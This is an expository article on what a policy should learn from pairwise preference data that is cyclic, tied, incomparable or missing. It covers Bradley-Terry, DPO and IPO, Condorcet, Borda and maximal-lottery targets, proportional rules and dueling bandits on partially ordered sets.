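# What a policy should learn from pairwise preferences that are intransitive, partial or missing

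## Pairwise preferences and the ways they can fail to give a ranking

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from comparisons instead of scores. A judge picks the better of two options, and a training method turns a dataset of many such picks into a rule for choosing. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give either one a calibrated score. Developers of language models use such picks to steer what their models write. Older uses include ranking, recommendation and psychology.

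If pairwise preferences rank the options from best to worst, the policy should favour the top one. Often they don't give a ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, some options are too different to compare, and judges never see most pairs.

### Comparisons as a bandit problem

The usual formal setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options and sees a numerical reward after each choice. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the "dueling" variant, in which the learner submits two options and finds out only which one won.

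The preference matrix P summarizes the judges' preferences. The entry P_ij, in row i and column j, is the probability that a random judge prefers option i to option j. The two entries for a pair sum to one, and an option against itself counts as 1/2. Option i beats option j when P_ij is above 1/2, and an option that beats all the others is a Condorcet winner. A policy π is a probability distribution over the options, such as always choosing a, or choosing a or b by tossing a coin. The matrix below is invented, as are all the matrices in this section.

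| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| b | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| c | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The majority verdicts give the ranking a, b, c, and a is the Condorcet winner. An ordinary bandit always has a well-defined best option, the one with the highest expected reward. Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that optimality is much less obvious with comparisons, because the definition of P allows cycles.

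Language-model training has the same form. The prompt is the context, the possible responses are the options, and the model is the policy. Each prompt has its own matrix. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats each entry as the probability that a random member of a population of annotators prefers one response to the other. An entry of 2/3 could therefore mean that two thirds of annotators always prefer a and one third always prefer b, or that every annotator prefers a two thirds of the time.

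The language-model case differs from the textbook bandit in two ways. First, the learner usually cannot choose which pair to ask about next. It gets a fixed batch of labels collected earlier, which is why *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem an offline contextual bandit. Second, the set of possible responses is effectively unbounded, so any batch covers a tiny part of the matrix. Which part depends on the sampling distribution µ, from which the compared responses are drawn. Often µ is the model before preference training.

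### From comparisons to a policy

Most methods first assume that the matrix has a simple shape. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option i a scalar reward r(i) and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function.

The formula fits the matrix above exactly, with rewards of about 1.39 for a, 0.69 for b and 0 for c. Adding the same constant to all three rewards doesn't change the fit, because the formula uses only their differences.

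Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when the odds of i over j equal h(i)/h(j) for some positive score h. The odds around any triangle of options must then multiply to 1, which gives a quick way to check whether any rewards could fit a given matrix. In the matrix above, the odds are 2 for a over b, 2 for b over c and 1/4 for c over a, and their product is 1. If the entry for a against c changes from 4/5 to 2/3, the ranking stays the same, but the product becomes 2, so no Bradley-Terry rewards reproduce the matrix.

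The other ingredient is an anchor. The reference policy πref is the model before preference training, and the training objective penalises distance from it:

maximise (average reward under π) − τ · KL(π ‖ πref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and τ is the regularisation strength. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to πref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write β for this weight in *Direct Preference Optimization*, while Halpern and colleagues use β for its inverse, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to πref in the first paper and lets it move further away in the second.

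Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of three methods that recur throughout the subject. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, normally using the Bradley-Terry model, and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to get a high reward minus the penalty.

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that τ times the log of π/πref can serve as the reward, so they put that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly as a classifier of winners and losers.

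Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which also trains the policy directly but replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. For each labelled pair, IPO moves the gap between the winner's log(π/πref) and the loser's towards the finite target 1/(2τ). DPO instead increases this gap without limit when every label for the pair agrees.

### Four cases that look alike

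#### A cycle

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| b | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Here a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The odds around the triangle multiply to 8, but Bradley-Terry requires them to multiply to 1, so the model fits badly. Whichever option a policy chooses, there is another that two thirds of judges prefer.

It is tempting to blame confused judges. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that no confusion is necessary. Take three voters, each with a perfectly orderly ranking:

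| | best | middle | worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c |
| Voter 2 | b | c | a |
| Voter 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each contest ends two to one, which gives the matrix above.

If three voters each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in eighteen, produce a cycle. Cycles become much more likely with more options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three labelers whose strict rankings follow a standard random model (the Luce model), the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The same paper shows that a reward model can represent a preference structure if and only if it has no such cycle. This test is looser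 than the triangle check because it depends only on which option wins each pair, not by how much. Even when a cycle exists among a thousand responses, it may involve only mediocre ones, with a clear Condorcet winner above them.

#### A tie

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| c | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 |

Judges split evenly between answers a and b. They clearly prefer both to c, a slightly worse copy of a with, say, a clumsy last paragraph. Bradley-Terry can represent these preferences by giving a and b equal rewards and c a lower one.

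#### Incomparability

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | none | 4/5 |
| b | none | 1/2 | none |
| c | 1/5 | none | 1/2 |

A judge may have no preference between a and b, and may not form one on further thought. *Decoy Bandits Dueling on a Poset* (Audiffren and Ralaivola, 2016) gives the example of comparing a documentary with a horror film. Philosophers distinguish this from a tie by asking whether a slight improvement to one option would make it better than the other, as it would if the two were exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates the test with Joseph Raz's case of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and Raz judged that a slightly improved legal career would still not be better than the musical one, so the two are not equal.

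The same test also works with c, a slightly worse copy of a. If a and b tie, b is preferred to c, but if they are incomparable, b and c are incomparable too.

Labelling forms usually require an answer. The dueling-bandit literature often gives each side half a point for indifference, and Audiffren and Ralaivola model a forced choice between incomparable options as a fair coin flip. Ties and incomparable pairs then both appear as 1/2, so no number of direct comparisons between a and b can distinguish incomparability from a very close contest. Audiffren and Ralaivola's remedy is the spoiled copy, which they call a decoy. The copy must not be too spoiled, because a film shown at 32 by 24 pixels, for example, would lose to films of any genre. The fair coin is also an assumption. If annotators who are forced to choose tend to pick the longer answer, the labels will show a preference that nobody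 holds.

Forced labels can also produce a matrix that no set of rewards fits, even when the judges have not contradicted themselves. Replacing each "none" with 1/2 makes the odds around the triangle multiply to 1/4, but rewards in a Bradley-Terry model require a product of 1.

Some philosophers attribute apparent cases of incomparability to ignorance or vague language, while Ruth Chang argues that such options are neither better, worse nor equal but stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". This dispute matters for a training method mostly because more information can help a judge who is merely ignorant.

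#### A pair nobody compared

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | ? | 4/5 |
| b | ? | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| c | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 |

The judges may have a strong view about a and b, but nobody asked them to compare the two. Pukdee and colleagues define the preference probability from the data, so it is undefined for a pair that never occurs there. Bradley-Terry still gives a value. Both options have odds of 4 against c, so the model assigns them equal rewards and sets the missing entry to 1/2. That may be a sensible guess, but it depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption, without which every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. More labelling would settle the preference between a and b, but not between the incomparable pair.

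Small samples make these cases harder to tell apart, so a cycle in sparse data is weak evidence that the judges' preferences are cyclic. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a single label for each of the three pairs can produce only a total order or a cycle. A three-way tie therefore looks like a cycle a quarter of the time (two of the eight possible outcomes). Even the matrix at the start, which has a clear ranking, yields an apparent cycle in 8 of 45 draws, or about 18%.

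### The target and the policy a method reaches

Which policy we should want, given a preference matrix that may have blanks, is a normative question. It is separate from the question of which policy a given dataset, loss and optimiser will produce, which we answer with mathematics and experiment. When Bradley-Terry holds, the two questions have nearly the same answer, because the option with the highest reward is also the Condorcet winner, and RLHF and DPO share the same optimal policy. Otherwise the answers can differ, and when they agree it can be by accident. For example, nothing distinguishes a, b and c in the cycle above, so an even three-way split is the natural target, but a method that starts from an even split and learns nothing will also end there.

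The word "converge" is ambiguous because it can refer to the amount of data, the number of training steps or τ. In a hypothetical example, DPO trains a policy on two options, with a uniform πref and a true probability of 0.8 that a beats b.

With unlimited data, the best policy plays *a* 80% of the time when τ = 1 and two thirds of the time when τ = 2. These are limits as the amount of data grows, and they depend on µ, the source of the data, because a pair that µ never produces stays blank however long the collection runs.

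Suppose instead that there are only three labels. The chance that all three favour a is 0.8³, or about 51%. If they do, the observed frequency is 1, and at any τ the loss keeps falling as the probability of a rises towards 1. No finite setting of the parameters reaches the minimum, so the final policy depends on when training stops. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran their own small examples for 18,000 steps. Stopping after 200 might give a quite different policy from the same data and loss.

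Shrinking τ also drives the policy to "always a", but the cause is the loss of the anchor rather than a shortage of labels. With unlimited data, the odds of playing a are 4^(1/τ) to 1, which already exceed a million to one at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches 0, any advantage, however small, is enough to make the policy always choose the favored action.

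## What the target is when every pair has been compared

Even if a developer knows every entry of the preference matrix P exactly, people can still disagree about what the policy should do, because the matrix records how judges choose between two options, while the policy has to choose among all of them. Voting theorists have argued since the eighteenth century about how to make that choice from pairwise preferences, and most of the targets proposed in machine learning come from their work.

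### The candidates

The Condorcet winner, which beats every other option head to head, is the obvious choice when it exists, but often it doesn't. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, found none in MSLR-WEB10k, a Microsoft dataset of web search rankings.

The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of options each of which beats every option outside the group. Every matrix has exactly one, because the full list of options always qualifies and, of any two qualifying groups, one must contain the other. Otherwise an option found only in the first group and an option found only in the second would each have to beat the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that option. In a three-way cycle it contains all three options, so the developer can use it to discard options but not to choose among those that remain.

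The Copeland rule picks the option with the most pairwise wins. It ignores the size of each win, as *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) notes. A Copeland winner always belongs to the Smith set, because each member of the set beats every outsider, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders. The rule often produces a tie, as in any three-way cycle.

The Borda score does count the size of each win. It is an option's average probability of winning against an opponent drawn from a sampling distribution µ:

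B(i) = Σ_j µ(j) · P_ij.

The textbook Borda score draws the opponent uniformly from the other options, and the scores in this section use the same distribution unless another µ is specified. If there are three options and every judge ranks them all, the score is equivalent to giving an option two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third, then rescaling. Some option always has the highest score, so a Borda winner always exists.

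A maximal lottery is a policy instead of a single option. Write P(π, j) for the probability that an option drawn from π beats option j, which is Σ_i π(i) · P_ij. Then π is a maximal lottery if

P(π, j) ≥ 1/2 for every option j.

No single option beats such a policy more than half the time. Neither does any mixture of options, because a mixture's win rate is an average of its members' win rates.

Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn's 1984 work made it widely known in voting theory. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered it several times. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) brought it to the dueling-bandit problem under the name "von Neumann winner". The paper lets the learner randomise, so its definition of "best" doesn't require a Condorcet winner to exist.

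### The comparison game

The name refers to a game in which two players each submit a policy. One option is drawn from each policy, and a randomly chosen judge picks the winner. Each player wants to win as often as possible.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that this game has a value v, the win rate that the first player can secure whatever the second one does. The game is symmetric, so the second player can also secure v. One player's wins are the other's losses, so v = 1 − v and v = 1/2. A maximal lottery is a policy that secures 1/2, so Dudík and colleagues conclude that every preference matrix has one. It is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning that if both players use it, neither gains by switching. Linear programming can find it.

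**If there is a Condorcet winner, always playing it is the only maximal lottery.** Let c be the Condorcet winner. A policy that always plays c wins more than half the time against every other option and exactly half the time against c, so it is a maximal lottery. Any policy that sometimes plays something else wins less than half the time against c, because it wins half the time when it plays c and less than half the time when it plays anything else. It is therefore not a maximal lottery.

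**An equilibrium never plays outside the Smith set.** Suppose π plays options outside the Smith set with positive probability. A rival can play only inside the set, in the same proportions as π does there. (If π never plays inside the set, the rival can play any member.) The rival wins more than half the time when π draws an option outside the set, and exactly half the time when π draws a member, because both then draw from the same distribution. Overall the rival wins more than half the time, so π is not a maximal lottery.

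An equilibrium can give no weight to some members of the Smith set. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3, and a fourth option d beats a with probability 0.55 but loses to b and to c with probability 0.9 each. Because d beats a, it is in the Smith set. But an even split over a, b and c beats d 75% of the time and wins half the time against each of a, b and c, so d gets no weight in equilibrium.

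Language models complicate this because each prompt has its own matrix. If the policy can choose its answer to every prompt separately, it can play the equilibrium of each matrix. A real model can't always do so, because its answers to different prompts depend on the same parameters. Dudík and colleagues handle a limited family of policies by treating each whole policy as an option and averaging its win rate over prompts. The averaged results can then form a cycle even when no single prompt has one, as majority votes can in Condorcet's paradox. For example, with three policies A, B and C and three equally common prompts, a judge might rank their answers A, B, C on the first prompt, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

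### A cycle with unequal margins

When every contest in a cycle is equally close, symmetry settles the answer. The invented matrix below has no such symmetry.

| | against a | against b | against c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Suppose 90% of judges prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a. The Borda winner is a, because of its large margin over b. But if the policy always plays a, 70% of judges would rather have c.

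The equilibrium has to tie with all three options. Let x, y and z be the probabilities of a, b and c, and measure each contest by its margin over 1/2, which is 0.4 for a over b, 0.1 for b over c and 0.2 for c over a. The three ties require:

- against a: 0.2z = 0.4y, so z = 2y
- against b: 0.4x = 0.1z, so z = 4x
- against c: 0.1y = 0.2x, so y = 2x

The weights are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and the equilibrium is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). Its win rate against a is (0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2, and the same calculation gives 1/2 against b and c. Any policy that leaves out an option loses to at least one option more than half the time. Without c, for example, a policy avoids losing to a only by always playing a, and then it loses to c.

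The option with the highest Borda score gets the smallest share. In any three-way cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Option c gets 4/7 because a beats b by the widest margin, so a policy that plays b at all needs plenty of c, which beats a, to offset b's heavy losses to a.

If the remaining 10% of judges switch to preferring a over b, raising 0.9 to 1, the margins become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 and the equilibrium becomes (1/8, 2/8, 5/8). Option a loses probability even though it has gained support, so maximal lotteries violate what social choice theorists call monotonicity. They do satisfy a weaker property, which here means that a's probability hasn't fallen relative to b's.

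If the developer records only which response won each majority, as the Copeland rule does, every win becomes 1 and every loss 0, all three margins are equal, and the equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Under the original matrix, this even split wins only (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.7)/3 of its contests with a, or about 43%. The 1 : 2 : 4 mixture is safe when one random judge compares two responses, while the even split is safe when the whole population votes on each pair and only the result of the vote matters. A language model usually faces one user at a time, which favours keeping the margins.

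This cycle also can't come from a population of judges who each have a consistent ranking. Such a judge agrees with at most two of the three statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so the three probabilities would add up to at most 2, but here they add up to 2.2. If each judge compared all three pairs, at least a fifth of them would have to give cyclic answers. Condorcet's three voters reach this limit exactly, with three probabilities of 2/3. The equilibrium exists either way, but the argument for respecting it is weaker when part of the cycle comes from inconsistency within judges rather than disagreement between them.

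Another doubt about randomising is that the definition assumes people value a mixture at the average of its parts. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail, using two driving policies, one tuned for comfort and one for speed. 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one, but a majority prefers a half-and-half mixture to either, because it is tolerably comfortable and tolerably fast. The paper proposes collecting separate comparisons for each criterion and choosing the policy whose scores come closest to a set of acceptable combinations. In its user study with simulated driving, people preferred the resulting policies overall to the von Neumann winner. The objection is strongest when judges experience the mixture itself, as a passenger does. If each judge sees a single response sampled from a language model,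 the mixture's win rate is by construction the average of its parts' win rates.

### When the majority winner and the Borda winner differ

Cycles are not the only source of disagreement. The next invented matrix has a clear ranking, with c over a and a over b.

| | against a | against b | against c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
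| c | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Option c beats each of its rivals with probability 0.55, so it is the Condorcet winner, the Copeland winner, the whole Smith set and the only maximal lottery. Option a beats b with probability 0.95, which gives it a clearly higher Borda score than c. Reward learning with no penalty ranks a first, because Bradley-Terry rewards fitted to all pairs with equal weight rank the options in Borda order, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*.

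#### The case for c

The simplest argument for c is that most judges prefer it to a. Jamieson and colleagues, who favour the Borda winner, concede that the Condorcet winner always beats it in a direct comparison. If the policy plays a, 55% of the people it serves would have preferred c.

It is unclear why b should matter, since nobody proposes to play it. But a has the higher Borda score only because of b, and if b is removed, c wins on both counts. Voting theorists test for a related fault with independence of clones, which requires that adding identical copies of an option leave the result essentially unchanged. Dudík and colleagues point out that Borda and Copeland winners both fail this test.

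For a general sampling distribution µ, the Borda score of a exceeds that of c by 0.45µ(b) − 0.05, so a wins if b makes up more than a ninth of the opponents, and c wins if b makes up less. With one copy of each option, b makes up a third of the field, so a wins. Adding seven copies of c reduces b's share to a tenth, which makes c the Borda winner. Adding seven copies of a instead also makes c the winner, because it reduces b's share by the same amount.

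Copeland is just as sensitive to duplicated options. In the unequal cycle above, each option has one win. Duplicating a gives c two wins, because c beats both copies.

A maximal lottery doesn't have this problem. A copy of a wins and loses exactly as a does, so adding it can only divide a's probability between the two, and the other options keep theirs. Dudík and colleagues consider this property crucial when a policy class contains many identical policies. It also matters for language models, because a model asked for ten answers may well produce several near-copies. Under the Borda rule, how often the model writes a bad answer b can decide which of two good answers ranks first.

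Social choice theorists have proved that the maximal-lottery rule is the only probabilistic voting rule that selects Condorcet winners, is independent of clones and satisfies reinforcement. Reinforcement means that if two groups of voters separately reach the same result, they also reach it when they vote together.

#### The case for a

Jamieson and colleagues imagine a set of t-shirt designs in which one design beats every other 51 to 49. A second design loses to the first 49 to 51 but beats all the rest 100 to 0. They think the second should clearly win, because it is far better liked against the rest and loses to the first only narrowly.

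The three-option matrix has a similar flavour. One population that produces it is the following:

| Share of judges | best | middle | worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | a | b | c |
| 50% | c | a | b |
| 5% | c | b | a |

Almost everyone ranks a first or second, while 45% of judges rank c last. A developer who wants to avoid answers that many people dislike has a good reason to choose a.

This argument is usually labelled "strength of preference", which is a little misleading. An entry of 0.95 means that 95% of judges chose a over b, but all of them may have cared very little. The Borda score measures how widely judges prefer an option to the other options. It reflects intensity only under a further assumption, such as a Bradley-Terry model in which a larger gap in reward makes a judge's choice more predictable.

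The other argument for a is robustness to estimation error. The Condorcet winner here depends on two entries of 0.55, and small samples can put such entries on the wrong side of 0.5. If the developer collects 25 labels for each of the three pairs, c is the estimated Condorcet winner in only 48% of datasets, a is in 31%, and the remaining 21% contain a cycle. Option a has a higher estimated Borda score than c in roughly nine datasets out of ten.

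The defender of c can reply that a small estimation error may move the target a lot but makes the policy lose only slightly more often. If the entry for c against a is really 0.45 rather than 0.55, the equilibrium jumps from always c to always a, but a policy that still plays c loses to a only 55 to 45. If every estimated entry is within ε of the truth, the equilibrium of the estimated matrix wins at least 1/2 − ε of its contests against any option in the true one. Bhatia and colleagues also note that the equilibrium can be unstable while its payoff, as Dudík and colleagues showed, is not. So the estimation argument is stronger when the goal is to identify the best option than when it is to find a policy that no option beats by much.

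Borda scores are also easier to learn in one sense, because dueling an option against a random opponent gives an unbiased sample of its score, which turns the task into an ordinary bandit problem. Jamieson and colleagues show that without further assumptions on the matrix, this reduction is close to the best possible. But if preferences can change adversarially over time, the Borda target becomes harder to learn than the Condorcet target. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives lower bounds on regret, the total shortfall from always playing the best option. With K options and T rounds, the bound grows like √(KT) for the Condorcet target and like K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for the Borda target. A learner that pursues the Borda winner has to keep testing options against weak opponents, and those duels add regret.

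Both sides have their mathematics right, but they disagree about whether options the policy won't play should influence its choice among those it might. If the opponents in µ represent something real, such as the products a customer will see next to this one, then overall performance against them is a sensible goal. If µ only reflects what the model that happened to generate the data tended to produce, it is hard to see why it should override a majority preference.

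### Representing groups in proportion

All of the rules so far always choose one option when the majority is clear. Kim and colleagues object to this and would prefer a policy that splits its answers roughly as the population splits. Suppose there are two options, and slightly more than half of the judges prefer a. Maximising reward and playing the equilibrium both lead to always choosing a, so nearly half of the judges never get the answer they prefer. A tiny shift of opinion can switch the policy to always choosing b.

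They assume that each judge has a complete strict ranking, and they group judges by favourite option. They then ask a rule to satisfy four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if some judges move an option up their rankings and change nothing else, its probability must not fall.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if every judge ranks one option above another, the policy must give it at least as much probability.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** the probability of each option must be at least α times the share of judges who rank it first, for some α above zero. The strictest version has α = 1.
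- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that misreports its rankings can raise its favourite only up to a limit that depends on its size. No group short of the whole population can make its favourite certain.

The Borda rule and maximal lotteries fail both proportionality and bounded manipulability. Random dictatorship, which picks one judge at random and selects that judge's favourite, satisfies all four axioms.

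| Rule | Monotone | Pareto efficient | Proportional | Bounded manipulation | Computable from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda winner | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Maximal lottery | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Random dictatorship | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of the judges rank the options a, b, c; 45% rank them b, a, c; and 25% rank them c, a, b. Option a wins under Borda, but the 45% can make b win by reporting the ranking b, c, a instead. Under a maximal lottery, the same false report creates a cycle, and by the margin rule above the equilibrium moves from always a to 50% a, 40% b and 10% c, so the group gets its favourite only 40% of the time. Maximal lotteries aren't a general safeguard against manipulation, though, because Kim and colleagues also construct a case in which a group of one third makes its favourite almost certain to be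 chosen.

Random dictatorship has a fatal practical problem, however. It requires each judge's favourite, and pairwise comparisons don't always reveal it. In the population tabulated above, 45% of judges rank a first and 55% rank c first. Consider a different population:

| Share of judges | best | middle | worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | a | b | c |
| 5% | a | c | b |
| 50% | c | a | b |
| 5% | b | c | a |

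This population gives the same preference matrix P, but now b is the favourite of 5% and c of only 50%. No method that uses only P can distinguish the two populations.

P does set an upper limit on each option's share of first choices. Everyone who ranks an option first prefers it in every comparison, so that share can't exceed the option's worst pairwise result. Kim and colleagues write u(i) for that worst result and set the policy's probabilities proportional to it. In the matrix where c beats a and b with 0.55, the limits are 0.45 for a, 0.05 for b and 0.55 for c. They sum to 1.05, so the policy plays a about 43% of the time, b 5% and c 52%. Each group gets at least 1/1.05, or about 95%, of its proportional share, whichever of the two populations is the real one. This rule satisfies all four axioms. In the manipulation example, the same lie raises b from 36% to only 45%, that group's real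 share.

The guarantee assumes that each judge ranks the options consistently, so it doesn't apply to the unequal cycle from earlier. In that cycle, the options' shares of first choices can be at most 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, which sum to 0.8. The shares have to sum to 1, so no population of consistent rankings fits.

Proportionality is incompatible with always choosing the Condorcet winner, because doing so gives zero probability to the favourite of anyone who prefers another option. This violates the axiom for every α. Kim and colleagues therefore multiply each option's weight u(i) by an exponential in u(i), whose rate is set by a sharpness parameter. At zero sharpness the policy is the proportional one. As sharpness grows, it concentrates on the option with the largest u(i), which is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. At a sharpness of 10, the policy in the 0.55 example plays c about 77%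 of the time and a about 23%.

They measured how much proportionality lowers the win rate on film preferences, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset and 100,000 sampled comparisons per run. The table gives each method's win rate against a uniformly random choice of film and its achieved α, the lowest ratio of a film's probability to its share of first choices.

| Method | Win rate | Achieved α |
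|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 0.778 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional rule, zero sharpness | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Proportional rule, high sharpness | 0.778 | 0 |

That is a large loss, although the win rate measures majority preference and so favours methods that follow the majority. The proportional approach was much less open to manipulation. By misreporting, a single group gained 0.061 in probability on average under reward maximisation, 0.012 under the equilibrium, and less than 0.001 under the proportional rule with sharpness set to 1.

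Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method working from pairwise preferences can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. The guarantee is therefore very weak for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible responses. The axiom also depends only on first choices. If every judge has a different favourite and the same second choice, a strictly proportional policy never chooses that second choice, even though everybody could have agreed on it.

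The more basic objection is that a minority view may be a mistake. If 90% of judges prefer one style of poem, giving the other style a tenth of the answers seems fair. But if the judges are choosing the dose of a medicine and the 10% in the minority are wrong, the proportional policy recommends the wrong dose one time in ten. Both cases produce the same preference matrix, so the developer has to choose between proportionality and majority rule based on what they know about the question the judges were answering.

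## What the target is when options are incomparable or pairs were never compared

The Condorcet winner, the Smith set and the maximal lottery all assume a full preference matrix. When some entries don't exist, a developer can still discard every option that loses to another one, and the remaining options form the undominated set. All the matrices in this section are invented.

### The undominated set

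An option is undominated if no other option is known to beat it. In *Bandits Dueling on Partially Ordered Sets*, Audiffren and Ralaivola call the set of undominated options the Pareto front and illustrate it with phone plans. The front contains the cheapest plan, the plan with the widest coverage, and any plan in between that no other plan dominates, so every customer can find a suitable plan in it.

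If every pair of options has a strict winner, an undominated option must beat all the others. The front then contains only the Condorcet winner, or is empty if there isn't one, as in a three-way cycle. Because the front can be empty, voting theorists need the Smith set.

A partial order is transitive, meaning that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. This rules out cycles, so a finite partial order always has at least one undominated option. If you start at any option and keep moving to one that beats the current one, you can never return to an earlier option, so you must eventually reach one that nothing beats. Most of Audiffren and Ralaivola's results don't need transitivity, but without it they have to assume that the front isn't empty.

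Incomparability causes the opposite problem for the Smith set, which becomes too large. Suppose a beats c, its slightly worse copy, and b is incomparable with both. The front is a and b. The Smith set also contains c, because b doesn't beat c and every member of the Smith set must beat everything outside it. The Schwartz set, another idea from voting theory, handles both problems. It is the union of the smallest groups whose members lose to nothing outside the group. Here it contains only a and b, and in a three-way cycle it contains all three options.

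If a forced choice between incomparable options is a fair coin flip, the front also gives solutions to the comparison game. Audiffren and Ralaivola note that any mixture of undominated options is then a maximal lottery, since each of them wins at least half the time against every option. In a partial order, every maximal lottery is also such a mixture. If a policy sometimes plays a dominated option, some undominated option j beats that option. Nothing beats j, so the policy's other options win at most half the time against j, and the policy as a whole wins less than half.

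The game narrows the target to the front but gives no reason to choose between always giving a, always giving b and mixing the two in any proportion. If the policy is penalized for moving away from πref, it keeps the proportions that πref gave to the incomparable options. That seems reasonable if the judges have no preference for the policy to learn, but the proportions may only reflect how common each kind of answer was in the model's earlier training data.

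### Finding the front by dueling

Most dueling-bandit algorithms look for a single best option. Audiffren and Ralaivola want the learner to find the whole Pareto front with few comparisons, without knowing in advance which pairs are comparable.

Direct comparisons can't distinguish incomparable pairs from very close ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a win rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 comparisons. Getting within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million, and even then one option could be preferred by a smaller margin.

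They therefore settle for an approximation with a tolerance ε. The approximation contains the whole front, possibly with some extra options, and any two of its members are within ε of an even contest. Their algorithm, UnchainedBandits, starts with a loose tolerance and picks one option as a "pivot". It compares each remaining option with the current pivots, drops any pivot that loses, and adds the new option if no pivot beats it. It then repeats this on the surviving pivots with a tighter tolerance. This removes bad options early, before the learner makes thousands of comparisons between close pairs.

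To measure the cost along the way, let Δ_i be the largest margin by which an undominated option beats option i. Comparing i with j adds Δ_i + Δ_j to the regret, so comparing two members of the front costs nothing. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret is at most of the order of

K · w · log(K/δ) · Σ 1/Δ_i,

where K is the number of options and the sum runs over the options outside the front. The width w is the size of the largest group of mutually incomparable options. It takes roughly 1/Δ_i² comparisons to detect a margin of Δ_i and each costs about Δ_i, which explains the 1/Δ_i in the sum. The width is 1 when the options have a complete ranking and K when no two are comparable. Audiffren and Ralaivola also prove a lower bound on the number of comparisons that grows with K · w, so nobody can find the whole front much more cheaply in general.

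Recovering the exact front takes extra information, such as the size of the front, or else decoys, the spoiled copies that separate a tie from incomparability. A decoy a′ of option a has to meet three conditions for some margin m:

- a beats a′ by at least m
- every option that beats a also beats a′ by at least m
- every option incomparable with a is also incomparable with a′.

Options a and b are then comparable exactly when a beats b′, or b beats a′, by at least m. Even if a is only slightly better than b, it beats b′ by a margin the learner can detect. However close a and b are, the test needs at most 4 · ln(4/δ)/m² comparisons, or about 1,750 for m = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

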